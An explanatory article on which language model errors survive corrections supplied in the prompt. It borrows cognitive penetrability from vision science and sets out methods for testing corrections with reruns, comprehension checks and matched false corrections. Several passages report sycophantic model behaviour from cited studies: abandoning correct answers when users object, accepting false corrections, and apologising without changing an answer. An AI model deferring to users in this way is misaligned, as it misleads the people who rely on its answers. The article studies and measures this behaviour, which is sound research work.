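# Which Language Model Errors Survive Explicit Correction in the Prompt, and Why

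## Background: illusions that survive knowledge, and corrections in a prompt

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two equal lines that look unequal. The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised it in 1889. Both lines have a pair of short fins at each end. On one line the fins fold back over the shaft, like arrowheads. On the other they splay outward, and most people see that line as longer. Measuring the lines and finding them equal doesn't change how they look.

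Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors that differ in a similar way. Some disappear once the user's message supplies the right fact or a suitable warning, while others remain even though the model can repeat the correction word for word. Cognitive scientists have studied the human version of this difference for decades and have a name for this resistance to correction.

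### Cognitive penetrability

The name comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who in *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999) calls a system cognitively penetrable if what it computes is "sensitive, in a semantically coherent way, to the organism's goals and beliefs". Most thinking meets this definition. His examples include solving crosswords, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and guessing the cause of a noise outside the window. When people learn something new, they do these things differently, in a way that fits what they learned.

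Semantic coherence is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. Suppose a viewer learns that the two lines are equal and is so annoyed that tears blur the drawing. The belief has changed what the viewer sees, but the blur has nothing to do with equality. The belief penetrates perception only if the lines come to look closer in length, because that is what the information implies. The change need not come from good reasoning, since Pylyshyn says in a footnote that guesses and rough heuristics count as coherent so long as they do not transform representations arbitrarily.

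Gross (2017), in *Cognitive Penetration and Attention*, draws a further condition from Pylyshyn's text, that the influence must be direct. Suppose you want chocolate, think it is on your left, and turn your head, so that you see a chocolate bar instead of a cupboard. Your belief changed what you saw, but only by changing what reached your eyes. Direct influence would mean that the visual process itself used the content of the belief. Gross notes that some writers drop the directness condition and many drop the coherence condition, and suggests that the same label may cover several different questions.

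Pylyshyn first used the idea for a more general purpose than explaining illusions. A computational theory of the mind can fit almost any data if its designer may adjust every part of it after seeing the data. In *Computation and cognition*, Pylyshyn (1980) therefore looked for a way to separate the mind's fixed capacities from the representations and procedures that a person uses on a given occasion. If goals, beliefs or inferences can alter a function, it is not one of the fixed capacities.

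Pylyshyn's claim about sight is narrower than the one people often attribute to him. He grants that vision as a whole is penetrable, but not what he calls early vision, the stage that works out such things as the three-dimensional shape of surfaces. Knowledge can act before early vision, by directing attention to one place or feature, and after it, when the viewer identifies what is there. For example, recognising a woman as Ms Jones may draw on anything you know about her, including where she is supposed to be today.

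A related idea, informational encapsulation, comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. A process is encapsulated if it cannot access information held elsewhere in the mind. Fodor thought this helps to explain why perception is fast, since it searches only a small store of information instead of everything the person knows. Encapsulation is about which information a process can access, while penetrability is about whether beliefs change its output in a sensible way. The two usually go together, but a process might have access to information and still not use it, and this possibility matters a good deal for language models.

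### The dispute over what belief does to sight

Not all psychologists accept that vision has an impenetrable part. In 1947 Bruner and Goodman reported that children perceived coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that the effect was greater in poor children. Hundreds of similar experiments followed. Enthusiasm faded when critics found flaws in them, but it later returned. Firestone and Scholl's 2016 paper *Cognition does not affect perception* counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects, such as heavy backpacks making hills look steeper and desirable objects looking closer.

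Firestone and Scholl argue that none of these papers gives compelling evidence that thought alters perception. They trace the results to six recurring problems, including confusing what people see with what they conclude, letting subjects guess the purpose of the study, and mistaking effects on attention or memory for effects on sight. One of their tests relies on the reason astigmatism can't explain the painter El Greco's elongated figures, as some people once thought it did. An eye defect that stretched his view of the world would also have stretched his view of the canvas, so the two distortions would have cancelled out.

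Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that thinking about unethical acts makes a room look darker. Subjects in the original study rated the room's brightness with a number. Firestone and Scholl had them pick a matching grey patch instead. If the room really looked darker, the patches would too, and the effect should vanish. It remained, so it cannot have been an effect on how things looked. In the backpack case, the effect came from subjects guessing what the pack was for. When another team told subjects that it held monitoring equipment, the pack no longer affected their estimates of slope.

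The journal printed replies alongside the article, and some of them are convincing. Balcetis and Cole object that a cover story does not remove the pressure to please the experimenter; it only leads subjects to a different guess about what the experimenter wants. They prefer measures that a cooperative subject would not know how to fake. In one of their studies, people had to stand at a set distance from either chocolate or dog faeces. If the chocolate looked closer than it was, they would have to stand *farther* from it to match the distance, which nobody trying to help would think to do.

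The more damaging replies concern attention. Firestone and Scholl treat much of attention's influence as a change of input, somewhat like moving one's eyes. Beck and Clevenger answer that attention retunes cells throughout the visual brain, including the primary visual cortex, according to what the person is looking for. Lupyan objects more broadly that dismissing an effect as "just attention" or "just memory" works only if attention and memory are separate from perception. The boundary between perception and cognition looks even less clear outside vision. Keller asks whether a person whose shoe hurts perceives or judges that it is uncomfortable, and sees no clear answer.

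These objections seem strong against the claim that cognition has *no* effect on perception, but much weaker against the original observation, because none of them shows that knowing about the Müller-Lyer illusion makes the lines look equal. *No Evidence of Narrowly Defined Cognitive Penetrability in Unambiguous Vision* states that people cannot learn to see and unsee an illusion by thinking about it. It is still unclear which parts of perception resist knowledge in this way. In 2024 *The Critical Trigger for Cognitive Penetration* still described the conditions for penetration as a matter of debate.

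### Beliefs that outlast their correction

Human reasoning, like perception, can resist correction. Information can keep shaping people's inferences after they have learned that it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

In the best-known experiment, by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a storage closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Readers then answered questions such as what might have caused the explosions. Many mentioned the paint and gas, including some who could recall the correction. The effect shrank when the correction came with another explanation, such as signs of arson. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang found in 2010 that warning people about the effect in advance also reduced it but did not eliminate it.

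Psychologists disagree about why this happens. One account is that the retraction leaves readers without an explanation of the event, and they prefer a false explanation to none. Another is that readers remember both the claim and its retraction, but a question about explosions brings the claim to mind more readily.

On either account, nothing prevents the correction from influencing the inference. Working out why a fire spread is the kind of process Pylyshyn counts as penetrable, and the same readers do better once they have a substitute explanation. So an error that survives a correction does not by itself show that the process was unable to use it. In both the illusion and the warehouse fire, people can state the truth and still make the error, but a better-worded correction helps only with the fire.

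### How a language model uses its prompt

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. The model receives each token as an identifying number, not as a string of letters. To produce an answer, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

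Nearly all current models are variants of the transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It calculates an update and adds it on. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule is:

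new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so layer 60 can, in principle, still read a result from layer 10.

Attention, which is only loosely related to human attention, moves information from one position to another. At each position, the layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by multiplying them number by number and summing the products. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results and adds the total to the residual stream. The feed-forward part handles each position on its own, and researchers have traced much of the recall of stored facts to it. After the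 last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

An answer therefore draws on two sources. One is the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and they stay the same during a conversation. What a model has learned in training is called its parametric knowledge. The other source is the context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. Context can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing the weights. For example, a model shown a few English words with invented translations may continue the pattern correctly. This ability is called in-context learning, and Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made it famous in their 2020 paper on GPT-3.

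Suppose a user tells a model that a museum moved from Lyon to Lille last year, then asks where the museum is. The model learned a strong link between the museum and Lyon in training, and "Lille" can reach the answer only if attention carries it forward from the earlier sentence. Both cities then contribute to the same running total, and the one with the higher score is the more likely output. Real models spread this work over many layers, but the simplified account shows how a model can have a correction in its context and still give the old answer. It also shows why a model's ability to repeat a correction is weak evidence that it will use it. Quoting the sentence about the move requires the model to copy "Lille", while giving the museum's address requires it to score "Lille" above "Lyon", which is a different and sometimes harder computation.

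The first stage of training teaches a model only to predict text. Developers follow it with post-training, in which they reward answers that follow instructions or that human raters prefer. Post-training makes models much more responsive to what a user writes, which helps when the user is right, but it can also teach them to agree with the user's mistakes.

Many models also write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Each token of this reasoning is added to the context, so a model can state a correction, work out what follows from it and use the result in a later step. An error that appears in an immediate answer may go away when the model reasons first.

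### The borrowed question

The question that carries over from cognitive science is which errors change when the right information is in the prompt. A *correction in context* is text in the prompt or conversation that gives the right fact, rule, warning or feedback without changing the model's weights. A *correctable error* goes away when the correction is present, and the model's answer changes in the direction the correction implies. A *persistent error* remains even though the model can show that it understood the correction.

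The phrase about direction keeps Pylyshyn's coherence condition, which requires that a correction's effect make sense given its content. Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1912 and the prompt supplies the right year, 1915. If the model then answers 1915, the error was correctable. If it answers 1909, the correction has had an effect, but not a coherent one. An experimenter who counted only changed answers would score both outcomes the same.

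There is no established taxonomy of language model errors based on cognitive penetrability. Researchers study these failures under other headings, such as knowledge conflict, anchoring and sycophancy. The closest precedent is probably Pylyshyn's 1980 paper, which proposed the penetrability test as a tool for theories that treat thought as computation. Those theories were about the human mind, however, and the analogy with a transformer is loose in several respects.

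Researchers have no agreed line between perception and belief in a language model, whereas Pylyshyn could point to a visual system that other scientists had already studied in detail. In a transformer, the same layers handle spelling, facts and instructions, and in the standard design attention at every layer can reach any earlier token in the context, which is close to the opposite of encapsulation. The main exceptions are in how the input is prepared. A prompt cannot change how software has already split its text into tokens, and many models that accept images process them before combining them with the user's words. Elsewhere, when an error persists, it is more likely that the model had access to the correction but used it poorly, as the readers of the warehouse story did.

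A person looking at the Müller-Lyer figure can say "they look unequal, but I know they are the same", which separates the appearance from the belief. A model can write the same sentence, but the words come from the same next-token process as its other answers, so they are not independent evidence of two states inside it. Researchers can examine the model's internal vectors, but they then have to interpret what they find. The lack of a separate inner report may matter less than it seems, since Mandelbaum argues in *Modularist explanations of experience and other illusions* that how people experience illusions is beside the point even for human vision, because encapsulation concerns the flow of information and not what seeing feels like.

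A sentence in a prompt is also not the same as a belief. A viewer who has measured the lines in an illusion has good grounds for believing they are equal. A model has only the text of the prompt to go on, and users often give chatbots false corrections. A model that accepted every correction would be unreliable, so resistance counts as an error only when the correction is true.

A finding that an error persists holds for a particular model and a particular set of corrections, and it can go out of date within months. Block, another of the commentators on Firestone and Scholl, separates the slow effect of learning on perception from the effect of a thought at the moment of looking. One can accept that years of practice change what a doctor sees in an X-ray and still deny that being told about a tumour makes it visible. Training and prompting a language model differ in much the same way, so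 an error that no prompt removes from one model may be absent from its successor, whose weights are different.

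## How to test whether a correction works

A model that gets a question right after a correction may not have used the correction. It might have got the question right on a second try without it, or it might accept whatever a user tells it. Testing a correction mostly means ruling out explanations like these.

### Collect errors that recur

It is best to test a correction on questions the model always gets wrong when asked many times in fresh conversations. A single wrong answer may not recur, because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) screened multiple-choice questions for the open model Qwen3.5-27B with seven probes. Five asked for only a letter, with the options shuffled, and two let the model reason first. Ni used the screen to find questions the model reliably gets right, but it also finds those the model reliably gets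 wrong.

Even a long run of identical answers doesn't prove that a model will always give that answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, drew 21 answers per question from each of eleven frontier models. They point out that when all 21 agree, the model might give the other answer up to 13% of the time, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing 21 matching answers.

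The answer key needs checking too. Ni had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 827 questions from MMLU-Pro, a popular set of hard multiple-choice questions, and it flagged 11.2% of the official answers as possibly wrong. Wrong keys are probably more common in a collection of errors, because a good model's correct answers are marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. Some of the errors that survive correction most often may therefore be correct answers.

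### Try corrections of different strengths

Suppose a shop raises the price of a £100 coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. The coat now costs £96, but a model asked for the final price keeps answering £100. Corrections can range from a vague hint to the answer itself.

| Correction | Example |
|---|---|
| General instruction | Work carefully and check your answer. |
| Warning that names the error | A rise and a cut of the same percentage do not cancel out. |
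| Relevant fact or rule | A percentage cut applies to the current price, not the original one. |
| Worked examples | A £50 hat goes up 10% to £55, then down 10% to £49.50. |
| Feedback on the particular answer | You answered £100, which is wrong. |
| Missing intermediate step | After the rise, the coat costs £120. |
| The answer itself | The coat costs £96. |

Each correction should have its own conversation, so that the model never sees two at once. The tester should record the weakest correction that works. If stating the rule is enough, the model can do the calculation and only needed reminding how. If the model gets it right only when the correction includes the answer, "£96", it may just be copying.

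The order is only approximate. "Wrong" carries less information than the rule, but on a yes/no question it reveals the answer. A worked example might also succeed where the intermediate step fails, so running the whole series is better than stopping at the first success.

The model also needs a reply limit long enough for it to use the correction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged the small open model Qwen3-4B with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model fixed 12% of its wrong answers when replies were limited to 96 tokens and 43% when the limit was 1,024. A tester who used the shorter limit would have classed many correctable errors as persistent.

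Scoring should rely on known answers where possible, because models are unreliable judges of whether a correction worked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examines cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed a fault only when it had feedback. When shown the fixed and unfixed versions side by side, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed one in 55% of cases with planted faults and 34% of cases from real conversations.

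### Rerun the questions without the correction

Some errors disappear by chance, and a tester who doesn't also rerun the questions without the correction will credit the correction with fixing them. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows this with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model that solved 57% of 378 short tasks at the first attempt. With up to eight retries in which the model saw its failed program and the test results, the total rose to 69%. With the same number of retries using only the original prompt, it rose to 75%, so the 12-point gain is not evidence that the feedback helped.

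Verma also tried showing the model its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong. This also scored 69%, so the test results made no measurable difference. Seeing the failed program seems to have caused the harm, because the model kept producing near-copies of it. The gap had closed in the 7B version of the model, so the harm may not carry over to the much larger models of 2026, but tests on those models still need a rerun.

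Comparing the results with a rerun without feedback can also change which model seems to benefit most. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted faults in good answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. Gemini scored higher with feedback, but the feedback raised its score by only 9.3 percentage points, compared with 35.2 for Qwen.

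The rerun should differ from the test only in the correction. Huang and Zhang, for example, replay the whole conversation and delete only the line in which the user objects. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) had no such matched comparison. It gave the correction right after the model's first answer, in the same conversation, so it could not separate the effect of the correction from the effect of being asked again.

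The retries being compared must also use the same randomness setting. If the software always picks the most probable token, a rerun returns nearly the same text every time, and chance recoveries can't show up. Verma had this problem and switched to random sampling for every kind of retry. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a check on a baseline that came from a single run without randomness. On 30 maths problems that Qwen-72B had failed, the model corrected itself 16.7% of the time in that run and 16.0% across five random reruns, so chance could not explain a gain of more than 50 points in the main experiment.

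An irrelevant correction makes a good second control. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a particular misconception, then gave them feedback about that misconception, feedback about a different one, or generic encouragement. The stronger models switched to the right answer in all three cases. One reply to the mismatched feedback cited the rule that absolute values cannot be negative, which appeared only in feedback the model had not received. The models were solving the problem again from scratch, and any prompt to look again would have had the same effect. Extra text can also change the results when it is unrelated to the question. When Ni added sentences about fog and soup to a misleading note, errors fell by 4 to 7 points.

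### Check comprehension separately

If a model misreads a correction, its error will look persistent even though the model never took in the right information. A comprehension check detects such misreadings by testing whether the model can state what the correction says. The question should require more than a quotation, because a model can copy text without understanding it. In the coat example, a suitable question would be "According to the message, which price does the cut apply to?"

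The tester should use a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the correction. In the original conversation, asking before the model answers would repeat the correction and so strengthen it. If the tester asked afterwards, the model's answer could influence how it restates the correction.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used a check of this sort when they told models that either the user or only a private grader would see their answers. The instruction made little difference to how far the models followed a user's false belief. Because the models could have simply ignored the instruction, the researchers separately confirmed that the models understood it and used it where it was relevant.

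A model can apologize without understanding a correction, or even changing its answer. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 20% of its right answers. Asking the original question again checks whether the answer has changed. In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this after each turn and left that exchange out of the conversation history. Later studies, including *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), also re-ask the question.

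### Work out the persistence rate

The persistence rate is the share of initially wrong items that are still wrong after the correction. Testers compare it with the share still wrong after a rerun without the correction. In an invented example, a tester has 100 errors that look stable, and the model has passed the comprehension check on all of them. On a plain rerun, 90 stay wrong, compared with 75 when the correction is included.

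The persistence rate is therefore 75%, against 90% on the rerun. It would be a mistake to say that the correction fixed 25% of the errors, since 10 of the 100 went away without it. The correction removed 15 of the 90 that would otherwise have remained:

share removed = (wrong on rerun − wrong with correction) / wrong on rerun = (90 − 75) / 90 ≈ 17%

This estimate is rough because it uses only 100 items. If the two runs were independent, the 95% margin on the 15-point difference would be about 10 points either way, so the share removed could be anywhere from about 5% to 28%. Several runs per item would narrow the range.

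The figure also depends on which items the tester counted. Suppose the original pool held 150 errors, and the tester excluded 50 because the model failed the comprehension check on them. Of those 50, 40 stay wrong on a rerun without the correction and 38 stay wrong with it. Over the whole pool, 130 errors remain on the rerun, and the correction removes 17 of them, or 13%.

Counting only the items whose corrections the model understood can bias the result, because those items are not a random sample. A model is more likely to understand a correction that is short or close to what it learned in training, and the errors such corrections address may also be the easiest to fix. The bias gets worse in comparisons between models. If one model understands 95 corrections and another only the 40 simplest, their rates are calculated from different sets of questions.

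A report should give both figures. The 17% measures how often the model uses a correction it has understood. The 13% is closer to the rate someone can expect when they write the correction into a prompt.

### See what the correction breaks

A correction can fix some answers and ruin others, so the test should include questions the model got right before. This matters most for general instructions and warnings, which people tend to leave in the prompt for every question. For example, a model with the warning about percentages in its prompt should still say that a £100 coat costs £100 after its price rises by £20 and then falls by £20.

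Lee gives a simple formula for the balance. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it then corrects, and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge raises accuracy only if the model's starting accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B, with full-length replies, started at 66% accuracy, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Its break-even point was 76%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

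Telling a model it is wrong can also do more harm than good. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22 to 32% of its right answers, depending on the version, and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. By Lee's formula, such a model gains from the challenge only if its accuracy is below roughly 20%.

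Longer tasks have the same problem within a single answer. In *Seq@K* (2026), annotators examined 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, but many of those still failed because the fix broke a requirement the previous attempt had met.

### Reword the correction and mask the answer

A result from one wording of a correction may not hold for others. Testing several paraphrases, written before anyone has seen the results, guards against this. Huang and Zhang ranked ten frontier models by how much they gave way when a user stated the opposite view, and again when a user merely questioned the answer. The two rankings were almost unrelated, and this held when the researchers reworded every line and ran the test on 80 new items.

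A correction's position in the prompt can matter as much as its wording. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B false notes on questions it almost always got right. When the note only named a wrong option, the error rate was 22% with the note after the options and 11% with it in the system message, before the question. When the note also included a persuasive false argument, the earlier position caused more errors, with a rate of 40% after the options and 67% at the start of the user's message. True corrections might behave differently from these misleading notes, but a tester should at least try more than one position.

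Feedback and hints can also give the answer away by accident, and then the test measures copying. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the final answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in the feedback. This filter would miss a hint such as "After the rise, the coat costs £120", which doesn't contain the final answer but leaves only one step to do.

### Give false corrections too

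A model that accepts every correction could get a perfect result on all the controls so far. It would fix every error when given the right answer, pass the comprehension check, and leave its errors unfixed after irrelevant feedback. Testers can detect such a model by giving it false corrections, which it would also accept.

Testing only false corrections has the opposite flaw. *Are You Sure?* (2023) measured how far accuracy fell when researchers questioned models' answers. A model that never changed its answers would have had the ideal score, as the paper acknowledges.

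The key measure is the gap between how often a model accepts true corrections and how often it accepts false ones. Suppose a model accepts 80% of true corrections. If it also accepts 60% of false ones, it is mostly deferring, and the 80% is weak evidence that it has learned anything from the content. If it accepts only 5% of false ones, something is making it tell them apart. When true and false corrections are equally common, 57% of the corrections it accepts in the first case are true (80 out of 140), compared with 94% in the second (80 out of 85).

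Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured how often models accept true and false corrections on MMLU-Pro questions. They argued for the right answer over three turns if a model's first answer was wrong, and for a plausible wrong answer if it was right. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the true corrections and 51% of the false ones, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99% and 97%. Llama accepted almost every correction, true or false, so its higher rate on true corrections is not evidence that it learns better from them.

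Ni's more recent test of Qwen3.5-27B includes a rerun for comparison. It used questions the model answered correctly only some of the time. A one-line note with the right answer fixed 80% of the model's wrong answers, against 21% on the rerun. A similar note with a wrong answer spoiled 28% of its right answers, against 5% on the rerun. After subtracting the rerun rates, true notes fixed about 59% of wrong answers and false notes spoiled about 22% of right ones. The difference is real, but the model still abandoned many correct answers after reading a note that gave no argument.

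A low rate of accepting false corrections doesn't show that a model handles corrections well, because it may reject true ones too. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the models had got wrong, so Opus's low rates came partly from rejecting correct answers. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026), which tested seven assistants, likewise found that a model that is willing to change its answers does not necessarily change them selectively.

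A fair test uses true and false corrections that match in length, tone and stated source. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared a user's bare insistence on a wrong answer with a reference note supporting the right one. Qwen3-8B abandoned 17% of its right answers when the user insisted, and corrected 54% of its wrong ones when given the note. This suggests that the model gives more weight to evidence than to pressure, but it can't show whether the model would reject a false reference note.

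A test that compares true corrections with false ones should also use the same questions for both. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four open models the answers of six simulated colleagues. Compared with a divided group, a unanimously wrong group added 47 percentage points to the share of right answers the models abandoned, while a unanimously right group added only 19 to the share of wrong answers they fixed. The researchers caution that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which could explain part of the gap. One way to avoid this problem is to take a question the model first got wrong and use it in two conversations, one with the true correction and one with a false correction that names a different wrong answer.

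False corrections can also show whether a model uses the content of a correction. If the prompt falsely says that the coat costs £110 after the rise, a 20% cut from that price gives £88. A model that answers £88 has used the false step, and in Pylyshyn's terms the influence is coherent even though the answer is wrong. If the model still answers £100, the false step had no visible effect. If it answers £96, it probably solved the problem afresh.

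Accepting a false correction is not always a failure. A model can check the price of a coat by arithmetic, but it can't check from memory whether a museum moved last year. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. When they told models how often a source had been right, the models followed the source more often if its stated accuracy was higher. For facts a model can't check, comparing well-supported and poorly supported corrections is more informative than comparing true and false ones.

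## How to find out why a correction failed

A correction can fail for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. More evidence may help if training strongly favours the old answer, but it won't help if the input lacks the information the model needs.

### Possible causes and what they predict

| Cause | What a tester should see |
|---|---|
| Misreading | The model fails the comprehension check, and a clearer wording fixes the error. |
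| Distrust | The model can restate the correction, and uses it more often when it comes from a better source. |
| Strong learned expectation | Each new piece of evidence makes the right answer somewhat more probable. |
| Information missing from the input | Rules and warnings do nothing, but presenting the input in another form helps. |
| Late suppression | Middle layers favour the right answer, and disabling certain later components brings it back. |
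| Learned way of responding | The model gets it right when the tester asks differently, for example by having it judge an answer instead of giving one. |
| Too few steps | The model succeeds if it can write out its reasoning, or if the prompt supplies an intermediate result. |
| No token for the output | The model can describe the right output but can't produce it. |

A missing token rarely explains an error about words, since a model can build almost any word from smaller pieces, but it can explain an error about symbols. For example, if a user asks for an emoji that doesn't exist, the model has no tokens that produce it, so it may output a similar emoji instead.

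The causes can overlap. The same failure may involve both late suppression, which describes where in the network the right answer is lost, and a learned way of responding, which describes what training rewarded.

### Add evidence and measure the odds

Suppose a model gives its old answer 1,000 times the probability of the right one, so that the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the right answer. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. The factor says how much more likely the evidence would be if the right answer were true than if the old one were. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

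log-odds after the evidence = prior log-odds + sum of the evidence

If each example in the prompt multiplies the odds by 4, five examples multiply them by 1,024 and bring them to about even. A factor of 1 has a logarithm of zero, so no number of examples with that factor will help.

The log-odds rise in equal steps, but the answers change abruptly. If each example multiplies the odds of the right answer by 4, the probability of that answer is 6% after three examples, 20% after four, 51% after five and 94% after seven. A tester who stopped at three would probably call the error persistent.

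Plotting the log-odds is therefore better than plotting the share of right answers. A line that starts low and climbs suggests a strong learned expectation. A flat line suggests that the evidence isn't reaching the answer or that the model treats it as irrelevant, and a tester needs other tests to determine which. When developers don't let users see token probabilities, a tester has to estimate the odds from many sampled answers, and 100 samples are too few to distinguish odds of 1,000 to 1 from odds of 10,000 to 1.

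Repeating the same correction is a poor way to add evidence. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) sent nine open models messages that proposed answers to arithmetic problems. Most of the models largely discounted an exact repeat. A second, different message still had an effect, but if it agreed with the first, its effect was smaller than the first's.

### How well the formula fits real models

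The idea that models update in this way goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* proposed that a model reading examples infers which of the patterns it learned in training produced them. For instance, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The proof covers artificial text generated by simple random processes. It also assumes that the model already knows the prompt's pattern and gives it some prior probability, since no number of examples can raise a prior of zero.

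Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of the formula to a real model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts contained up to 128 examples of yes/no answers in keeping with an unusual persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples:

log-odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

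Here *b* is the prior log-odds, *N* is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly extra examples lose value. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data, and 0.97 with the number of examples needed for the persona to take over.

Diminishing returns can greatly increase the number of examples a tester should try. If α were 0.5, the error with odds of 1,000 to 1 would need about 25 examples instead of five. The fit is close, but it describes average behaviour in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The examples also demonstrated a way of answering, and correcting a fact may work differently.

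Other tests show that models aren't strictly Bayesian. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had models generate more data before making a prediction. The generated data contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction. Over longer runs they did, and the paper reports such violations for Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

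The form of the evidence matters too. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told nine open models about 64 tosses of a coin, either by listing every toss or by giving only the totals. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses it would take to equal the weight each model gave the old evidence, which should be 64 in both cases. The models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the totals the weight of 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

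Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the list, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both about the right weight. For models like GPT-6 Sol, a tester should present the evidence in more than one form before concluding that it has no effect.

Models also differ in how far evidence shifts their estimates overall. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), 16 pieces of evidence multiplied the odds on the true hypothesis by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning and by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5.

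A Bayesian would keep all of its initial preference and add the new evidence to it. Kawada and Kellis found that the nine models they tested kept only 20 to 65% of theirs, in log-odds, once a message proposed an answer. That should make corrections easier, at least in arithmetic. The initial preference still mattered a good deal. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone suggested it, compared with 6% for other wrong answers that were about as far off.

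The formula is therefore most useful for telling whether evidence affects a model's answer at all and roughly how much more evidence it would take to change it. A good fit doesn't show that the model reasons by Bayes' rule.

### Change the source and the question

To test for distrust, a tester can keep the fact the same and change only where it comes from. Kawada and Kellis had a user suggest the same wrong answer either as a calculator's result or with the words "I believe the answer is". All nine models accepted the answer less often when the user stated it as a belief, by a median of about 18 percentage points. If a true correction starts to work when it comes from a better source, distrust was probably part of the problem. The tester should also try a false correction from the same source, since the source label alone may be enough to make a model accept it.

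A tester can check for a learned way of responding by asking for the same knowledge in another form. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve open models logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When a message proposed an invalid solution, the models adopted it 93 to 100% of the time. The rates were just as high for solutions that the same model had rejected when asked only to judge them. Qwen3-32B, for example, adopted every invalid solution after rejecting all of them in the judging task.

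The models seem to have known the answer and not used it, but the judging test can't confirm this because it contained only invalid solutions. A model that called everything invalid would have had a perfect score. A separate test suggests that eleven of the twelve models could check single conditions of the puzzles if they wrote out their working. When they had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. The models may have tended to adopt whatever the message proposed, or they may not have done the check while answering.

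### Give the model room to reason

Comparing the model's immediate answers with those it gives after written reasoning tests whether it had too few steps. A transformer has no loop from its last layer back to its first, so its layers limit how many successive steps it can use to produce one token. Written reasoning allows more steps than this.

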